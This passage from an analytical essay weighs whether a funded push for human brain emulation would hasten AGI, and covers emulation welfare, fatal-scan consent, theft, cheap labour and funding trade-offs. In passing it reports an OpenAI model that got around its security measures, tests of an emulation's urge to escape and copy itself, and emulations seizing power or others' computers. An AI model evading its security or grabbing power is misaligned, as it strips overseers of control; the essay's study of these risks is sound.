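The memo contradicts itself about what the 0.8 days means. Its text says that the time until AGI cancels out, but its table labels the result "per year of AI timeline", which suggests that the same $100 million would save eight days if AGI were ten years away. To see which is right, let *A* be the number of years until AGI, *F* the share of progress that comes from neuroscience, *S* the yearly spending and *I* the investment. Neuroscience as a whole brings AGI forward by about *F* × *A* years. The investment is a fraction *I*/(*A* × *S*) of everything spent before AGI, so it brings AGI forward by

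*F* × *A* × *I*/(*A* × *S*) = *F* × *I*/*S* years.

The result does not depend on *A*, so the text is right. A single investment of $100 million brings AGI forward by 0.8 days in total, whether AGI is five years away or twenty. The label in the table would be correct for a programme that spent $100 million every year. Over ten years, that would cost $1 billion and bring AGI forward by about eight days.

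A human emulation would need far more than $100 million. At $30 billion, in line with Schons's budget, the same formula gives 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months. The result depends heavily on how much neuroscience counts as relevant, and even the memo gives two ranges.

| Yearly spending on relevant neuroscience | AGI comes sooner after $100 million | AGI comes sooner after $30 billion |
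|---|---|---|
| $500 million (*State of Brain Emulation 2025*) | 2.2 days | 1.8 years |
| $1.4 billion (the memo's 7%) | 0.8 days | 7.5 months |
| $3 billion (middle of the memo's other range) | 0.4 days | 3.6 months |

The formula could easily exaggerate the effect of a large programme. Much of the $30 billion would pay for microscopes, storage and proofreading, from which AI developers would learn very little. The programme would also spend a lot of the money near its end, on scanning a human brain, and money spent after AGI arrives can't make AGI come sooner.

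There are also reasons to expect more spillover than the formula gives. Emulation researchers would concentrate on how brains compute and learn, while much other neuroscience doesn't interest AI companies. The 3% is uncertain too. djbinder supports it partly by noting that AI companies spend 25 to 100 times as much as governments and charities spend on relevant neuroscience. By djbinder's reasoning, the companies would presumably spend more on neuroscience if it were a bargain. But a company has little reason to pay for basic discoveries that its competitors can read about.

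### The chance of a single large breakthrough

djbinder thinks neuroscience will most likely contribute nothing, and the 3% is an average that allows for larger contributions. In another model from the memo, deep learning runs into an obstacle and the missing idea turns up in the brain. If this has a 20% chance of happening in any decade and would bring AGI forward by five years, the average effect is one year per decade, or 10% instead of 3%.

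Suppose $1.4 billion a year of ordinary neuroscience has this 20% chance over a decade, and a push adds $30 billion, roughly tripling total spending. If each dollar is equally likely to produce the discovery, the chance rises from 20% to about 50%. The push would then bring AGI forward by a year and a half on average, though the actual effect would be either zero or very large.

The timing would make this especially bad for the emulation strategy. If language models and their successors lead to AGI within a few years, both emulation and a discovery about the cortex will come too late to matter. The discovery matters most if current methods stall, which is also when emulation would otherwise have time to arrive first.

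### Does emulation gain more time than AGI?

The second condition requires a large speed-up and the third requires little added risk. These conflict because the research that would speed up emulation most is also the most likely to help AI. Better microscopes and proofreading tools offer little that AI developers can use, but they can't do much to speed up the slowest work, which is finding out how neurons behave and learn. Avoiding research on learning rules would therefore make a programme safer but slower.

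A push makes emulation more likely to arrive before AGI only if it brings emulation forward by more than it does AGI. Suppose emulation is due at the start of 2048 and a push doubles the pace, so that emulation arrives ten and a half years early, in mid-2037. The next table uses the same two sets of AGI forecasts as before, one from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and one from someone with short timelines.

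| Scenario | Emulation first, panel's view | Emulation first, short-timeline view |
|---|---|---|
| No push | 64% | 5% |
| Push, with no spillover | 83% | 10% |
| Push brings AGI forward 7.5 months | 81% | 10% |
| Push brings AGI forward 5 years | 74% | 8% |
| Push brings AGI forward 10.5 years | 64% | 5% |

A spillover that brings AGI seven and a half months sooner hardly affects the race. A breakthrough that brings it five years sooner cancels about half of the benefit of the push for emulation, and a gain of ten and a half years cancels all of it.

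Raising the chance that emulations come first isn't enough to justify the push, because whenever AGI still comes first, people have lost preparation time and gained nothing. Suppose that having emulations first would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. On the panel's view, a push that brings AGI seven and a half months sooner raises the chance of emulations coming first by about 17 points, so it lowers the risk by 1.7 points on average. The lost months would outweigh this benefit only if each extra year of preparation lowered the risk by more than about 2.7 points. But if there is only a 10% chance that emulations would help at all, as djbinder thinks, the average benefit shrinks to 0.17 points. The push then does more harm than good if a year of preparation lowers the risk by more than about 0.3 points, which is easy to believe.

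If AGI timelines are short, the benefit of a push for emulation is even smaller, but so is the downside, because AGI would usually arrive before the programme had spent much of its money or learned anything that AI companies could use.

### Secrecy and selective funding

According to the LessWrong post, it is implausible that a project could keep its discoveries secret until it had a working emulation. People change jobs and take their knowledge with them, and just learning that a method works encourages others to try it. The physical scale of a human brain scan would also attract attention.

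Secrecy would slow emulation as well, because such a small field needs to share more data. Outside scientists couldn't check a secret project's claims, and Eon's virtual fly showed how much such claims need checking. The public would also have to trust a hidden organisation with the first digital people.

A less drastic remedy is to pay only for research that helps emulation more than it helps AI. Eth proposed nanoscale neural probes, tiny devices to record activity inside a living brain at a finer scale than single cells. He thought emulation would almost certainly require them, while neuromorphic AI might manage without them, because its developers could replace anything they didn't understand with an algorithm of their own. Byrnes's reasoning counts against the probes. He wants to delay the discovery of the brain's learning rules, and probes that showed synapses changing as an animal learned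 would be one of the best ways to discover them. Byrnes is more convincing on this point, since neuromorphic AI needs those rules much more than it needs a complete map of the brain.

Other writers on LessWrong have suggested funding scanners but not models of neurons. One reader objected in 2020 that companies could use the scans directly, by training artificial networks to imitate recorded brain activity. Scientists will collect brain data for decades before anyone completes an emulation, and he doubted that they would leave it unused until then. His objection applies more to recordings of activity than to wiring maps of dead tissue, so a cautious funder might publish the maps and restrict the recordings.

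Selective funding can postpone the dangerous work but not remove it. A programme might map human brains first and study learning last, which would leave AI companies less time to exploit the results. But it would need to know the learning rules before it could test a mouse emulation properly, and the tests could take years. If they took eight years, people who knew the rules would have that long to build neuromorphic AI before anyone could responsibly scan a volunteer.

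## What other harms could a push for emulation cause?

Apart from hastening AGI, a push for emulation could harm the emulations, the people and animals whose brains researchers scan, and society at large. It could also take money from other work on AI safety. The most serious harm is probably suffering during development, because each failed attempt might be an impaired conscious mind. Recent studies barely cover this. Zanichelli and colleagues leave out ethics and consciousness. The memo by djbinder does too, so its low estimate of the strategy's value doesn't count any suffering the strategy causes.

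Which of these harms count against a push depends on whether someone would eventually build emulations without it. If so, only the harms that haste makes worse count against it. A push would change only the date of the others, though they are still reasons for laws and safeguards. Without a push, however, AGI may arrive first and leave nobody with a reason to build emulations. A successful push would then be responsible for all the harm emulations caused.

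| Harm | Does haste make it worse? | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering in failed emulations | Yes, if teams run many versions before they understand the failures | Short runs, and rules for when to stop |
| Cruel tests on emulated animals | Yes, for the same reason | The same limits as for real animals |
| Volunteers who die in failed scans | Yes, if scanning starts before animal tests finish | Scanning only people who have already died |
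| Emulations without legal rights | Yes, if they arrive before the law is ready | Legislation in advance |
| Theft and forced copying | Yes, if security lags behind | Secure computers |
| Concentration of power | Yes, in a race | Several independent institutions |
| Subsistence wages | No, they depend on cheap computers | Limits on copying |
| Less money for other safety work | Yes, because a faster programme costs more | Funding in stages |
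| Lost credibility | Yes, if deadlines are unrealistic | Published tests and failures |

### Would an emulation be conscious?

Philosophers who worry about the welfare of AI systems often regard a faithful emulation as the clearest case of a digital mind that matters morally. According to Foresight Institute, Robert Long, then at the Center for AI Safety, called it an easy case at the 2023 workshop because emulations would have so much in common with humans. A faithful emulation would say it was in pain because it had a working copy of the circuits that make a person say so, whereas a language model may talk about pain only because it was trained on what people write about it.

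In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 researchers and forecasters how likely it was that different kinds of computer system could, in principle, have subjective experiences. The median estimate was 88% for brain simulations and 70% for machine learning systems. These figures may be too high, because the survey probably attracted people who already took digital minds seriously.

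The usual argument for conscious emulations depends on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. Suppose surgeons replaced someone's neurons one at a time with chips that did exactly the same job. She would behave as before, and would still say that she could see colours and feel pain. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks it implausible that her consciousness could fade without her noticing, so he concludes that she would stay conscious.

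Opponents reply that running the right software is not enough for consciousness. A simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet, they argue, so a simulated brain may not feel anything. The neuroscientist Anil Seth won the 2025 Berggruen Prize for an essay arguing that consciousness belongs to living things and not to computation, according to the newsletter *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution*. *Replication Ethics* (2017) takes no side but notes that scientists have no firm facts about consciousness that would rule such theories out. A functionalist can answer that some things survive simulation, since a simulated calculator really does add. No experiment has settled whether a mind is more like a storm or more like addition.

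Functionalism is less widely accepted than the survey might suggest. Caviola and Saad cite a 2020 poll in which it was the most popular account of consciousness among philosophers of mind, but only 36% accepted or leaned toward it.

Ignoring possible harm to emulations would be risky even if we doubt that they would be conscious. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) think it reasonable to give a human emulation at least a 50% chance of being conscious and having interests that matter morally. They think it unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that its interests matter as much as a person's. Even a 1% risk is far more than people accept from an airline or a drinks company.

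### Failed attempts and emulated animals

The flawed emulations that come first are more worrying than a good copy of a healthy volunteer, which might feel much as she did. Bradley and Saad imagine a company that emulates a human brain in 2080, using scans of thousands of volunteers. The emulation, called Emma, can't think coherently at first because her starting state is an average of many brains. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, she reaches a state like dreaming or psychosis. It takes about another million years of trial and error before she can think clearly.

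Bradley and Saad don't present this as a forecast, and it is far beyond the hardware of the 2020s. A later stage of Emma's training fits ten million subjective years into just under two years in the outside world. At 5 times human speed, the most that djbinder thinks possible, this would take about a million emulations running at once. They would need about 20 billion chips, 200 times the number forecast to exist by the end of 2027. But it would be bad for even one emulation to spend a week in terror. Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains, so it could start out confused in the same way.

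Haste would increase the risk that emulations suffer. A team racing AGI has a reason to run hundreds of variants at once and keep whichever works best, instead of taking the time to stop each faulty one early and find out what went wrong. The team would also have trouble recognising suffering, because a damaged emulation's activity might not resemble anything scientists had seen in a healthy brain. Bradley and Saad add that a company has more incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering than to prevent the suffering itself.

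Researchers could reduce the harm by testing emulations of single brain regions first, limiting how long a whole brain emulation runs, and stopping it if its activity resembles pain. They could also switch off the circuits for pain. But people and animals use pain to learn what to avoid, and Bradley and Saad warn that an emulation without pain would probably function worse.

Emulated animals would face these problems before emulated people did. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) considers their moral status uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy, under which people judge the treatment of a virtual animal as they would that of a real one. In Sandberg's example, quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, anyone who thinks it cruel to pinch a mouse's tail should see the same cruel impulse in somebody who pinches an emulated mouse's simulated tail. He said in a talk, summarised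 in IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), that since nobody can know whether such animals suffer, it is better to be safe than sorry.

Emulation could also spare real animals from experiments. Scientists could use one good mouse emulation for thousands of experiments and restore it from a saved copy after each, although restoring it wouldn't undo any pain it had felt. Many animals would still die in developing the emulation, since every brain map requires a dead animal.

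The principle of analogy would be easy to put into practice. A committee that already approves experiments on mice could apply the same limits to emulated mice. This would cause some delay, which researchers in a hurry would be tempted to avoid.

### Testing an emulation may mean mistreating it

The repeated tests that might show whether an emulation can be trusted could also involve treating it very badly. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company repeatedly makes Emma believe she has escaped into the real world and gives her chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, engineers erase her memory, adjust her brain and try again. They also put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values survive. Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in her treatment: the company creates her only to use her, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her,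 brainwashes her, watches her constantly, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no political voice.

The obvious remedies don't work very well. Emma can't give informed consent to a test that works only if she doesn't know about it. Engineers would have to manipulate her to make her want to serve people. Giving her years of pleasure afterwards would not help the versions they had already deleted.

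A person-specific emulation would be easier to test ethically than a generic one. A volunteer could agree before the scan to a year of deceptive tests, and the emulation would remember agreeing. If it changed its mind halfway through, though, testers who carried on would be holding somebody prisoner. A generic emulation, which will probably come first, would have no earlier life in which it could have agreed to the tests.

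Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay such minds until they have solved these problems. Caviola and Saad's participants had mixed views about a moratorium on all digital minds until 2040, but leaned slightly in favour. Such a moratorium would rule out a push to deliver an emulation in the 2030s, though it would hardly affect one due in 2048.

Supporters of a push can reply that mistreating some emulations is a lesser evil than human extinction. Bradley and Saad are suspicious of this kind of argument because people have often used it to excuse atrocities against outsiders. They also discuss a company that mistreats its emulations because a less ethical rival might otherwise get there first. Companies create the race they fear if they all reason this way.

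The lesser-evil argument is stronger for the safety strategy than in the story, where governments have banned more powerful AI and the company mostly wants useful workers. But it still requires good evidence that emulations would prevent a catastrophe. If they have only a 10% chance of helping, as djbinder estimates, it is hard to justify treating many possible people this way.

### Consent to a fatal scan

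Because scanning destroys the brain, a living volunteer would have to agree to die without knowing whether anyone would wake up afterwards.

To survive, she needs the emulation to work, to be conscious and to be her. *Replication Ethics* separates the last two conditions. A conscious emulation with all her memories might still be a new person who resembles her, in which case she has died. Suppose she gives the emulation an 80% chance of working, uses the survey's 88% for consciousness, and gives a 50% chance that it would be her. Her chance of surviving is then about 35%. Years of tests on mice could raise the first number, but she would learn almost nothing from them about whether the emulation would be conscious or would be her.

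If Seth is right and software can't be conscious, an emulation could do years of safety research without suffering, but every volunteer who hoped to live on in a computer would have died.

The law would also be an obstacle. In most countries, killing someone is a crime even if she consents. Places that allow assisted dying restrict who can have it and how doctors may carry it out, and none of their laws were written with brain scanning in mind. It would be easier to scan people who had agreed to donate their brains after death. However, the brain starts to deteriorate within minutes of death, so the donation would need careful planning. Researchers also couldn't record the activity of a dead brain, though they might use recordings made before death.

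Haste would pressure researchers to use living volunteers before the method was ready. Sandberg has warned against this kind of progress, saying "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses", according to Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*.

Even a successful emulation would be in a difficult legal position. The law would regard the donor as dead, so her heirs would inherit her house and her marriage would end. The emulation would probably count as software, which the computer's owner could copy, sell or delete. If the owner ran two copies, both would remember owning the donor's house.

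The donor could set up a trust before the scan to pay for the emulation's computers and give human trustees a duty to protect it, as American pet owners can do for their animals. The trust would have to be large, because at $40,000 an hour, one emulation would cost about $350 million a year to run. Storing it while paused would cost only about $840,000 a year, so a company that ran short of money would have a strong reason to pause it and perhaps never start it again.

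Legislators could decide in advance who may switch an emulation off and what it may own. They may be slow to do so, because participants in Caviola and Saad's study expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds can suffer or flourish. A push that brought emulation forward by ten years would leave ten fewer years to pass these laws.

### Theft, copying and cheap labour

An emulation is a file, so people can steal it. Copying its data, about 3.5 petabytes, would take about a month over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The thief would then need about 20,000 advanced chips to run the copy at full speed, which for now would limit the crime to governments and very large companies. The thief could question the emulation about its secrets and, each time it refused to answer, restore the saved copy and try a different approach, repeating this thousands of times.

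An emulation's legitimate owner would have the same power over it. The company Bradley and Saad describe ends up preparing special editions of Emma for militaries and totalitarian regimes. Whoever owned the first emulations would choose which people to copy and what the copies worked on. AISafety.info's *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?* also warns that an emulation running thousands of times faster than a person could gain great power for itself and be corrupted by it. Limiting emulations to 5 times human speed would make this less likely at first.

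*Sims and Vulnerability* argues that protecting emulations depends more on how institutions are designed than on individual ethics, and that several competing institutions would probably protect them better than one central authority. A badly treated emulation might find a better host, provided it had a legal right to leave. Relying on several institutions is in tension with plans for a single leading project that uses its head start to work on safety. Although competition between hosts could protect existing emulations, competition between developers to build the first ones would encourage all of them to cut corners, and might lead rival governments to steal or sabotage each other's work.

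Robin Hanson, who has written a book about the economics of emulation, expects copying to transform the labour market even without theft or coercion. If an emulation costs $20 an hour to run and does work worth $100 an hour, people will keep making copies until wages fall to about $20, the cost of running one. This would happen much faster than human population growth could cause it, because an emulation takes only hours or days to copy. Biological people who depend on wages would lose their jobs.

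According to Foresight Institute, Hanson told the 2023 workshop that the transition could take less than a decade and that most emulations would be copies of the most productive people. They would work long hours for subsistence wages in a virtual world without pain, hunger or disease. Whether that is a good life is debatable, but the few people copied so widely would have been selected for their productivity and might mind it less than most people would.

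Hanson's scenario depends on cheap emulations. If computing costs halved every three years, the price of an emulation would take 33 years to fall from $40,000 an hour to about $20. Even then, employers would have no reason to use emulations if AI could do the same work for less. A push wouldn't cause low wages by itself, and an earlier start might give governments decades to prepare, because the first emulations would be too expensive to replace many workers.

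### Why emulation might be safer sooner

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) make a more general version of this argument in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* They conclude that the danger probably depends on the order in which the required technologies arrive. Emulation needs fast computers, good scanners and an understanding of how neurons work, and whichever arrives last determines how sudden the change is.

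If computers are the last obstacle, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and their numbers will grow only as hardware improves. For example, 100 million H100s, the total number forecast to exist at the end of 2027, could run at most 5,000 emulations if they did nothing else. If neuroscience is the last obstacle and computing capacity has grown a thousandfold by then, the world could run five million emulations soon after the breakthrough. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore think that, broadly speaking, it is safer for emulation to come sooner.

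This favours a push, though less than it did in 2014, because AI companies have since built enormous numbers of chips that could run emulations. It also conflicts with the reason for wanting emulations, since a few slow, expensive ones could do little about a dangerous AGI.

Eckersley and Sandberg suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Many scans would then already exist by the time they did, so the first generation of emulations would include more people. This would presumably make it harder for copies of one person, or for one company, to dominate.

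Researchers who don't yet understand the brain can't be sure which molecules to record, so their scans might be useless. Scanning people before understanding the brain is therefore acceptable only if they have already died and knew beforehand that their scans might never lead to anything.

Eckersley and Sandberg think computer security matters just as much. If owners can keep control of their computers, an emulation that wants to copy itself has to pay for the hardware or find somebody who will. If computing power is easy to steal, hostile emulations or the people who control them could take over other people's machines and fill them with copies. They think emulation would then be much more likely to destabilise relations between countries.

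They apply the same test to openness. Publishing the methods and software would make emulation safer if computers are secure, but could put the technology in the hands of anyone able to steal the hardware if they are not. They tentatively favour openness because they see some reason to think computers can be made secure. The OpenAI model that got around its security measures in September 2026 is a reason to be less optimistic. Lisa Thiergart, who spoke about AI safety at the 2023 workshop, stressed confidentiality instead. A programme could reasonably publish its tests and brain maps early, but wait to release software that runs a human emulation until outside experts hired to attack its computers had failed.

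### Money, talent and credibility

Money spent on emulation can't pay for other safety work. At the workshop, Thiergart described this as a trade-off under limited capital, with emulation expensive and its benefits uncertain. By djbinder's estimate, early spending on emulation lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. A safety project that achieved one basis point per billion would reduce the risk more than three times as much for the same money.

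How much a push would take from other work depends on where its money and staff come from. Another speaker, Judd Rosenblatt of the technology company AE Studio, asked whether AI safety is short of capital. If good safety projects already have enough money, emulation displaces very little. A medical charity that pays for a mouse connectome probably wouldn't have funded AI safety anyway. Few people who build microscopes would otherwise be working on AI safety, but many of the machine learning researchers needed to fit brain models could be. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey also expected that work on the welfare of digital minds might compete with AI safety for money, talent and regulators' attention. An emulation programme would need to pay for this welfare work as well as the emulation itself. A rushed programme would need more money, because it couldn't wait for each stage to succeed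 before funding the next.

A push with a deadline is also likely to lead projects to promise too much. To persuade a funder that emulation can arrive before an AGI expected in 2032, a project has to claim it can deliver by then. If it fails, people may remember the broken promise for years. When Caviola and Saad asked which kind of digital mind would come first, some participants cited the Human Brain Project's unmet goals as a reason to expect emulations late or never, and added that funders now prefer AI projects that look feasible and profitable. Eon's claim to have uploaded a fly drew similar criticism on a smaller scale.

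The field is so small that one discredited project can damage the reputation of nearly everyone in it. Rao reports that at the 2024 workshop, Sandberg recommended treating critics as an "unpaid focus group" and answering them with clearer measures of success and workshops on ethics. A project could start by publishing the tests its emulated fly or mouse must pass before anyone scans a person, and committing to report any failures.
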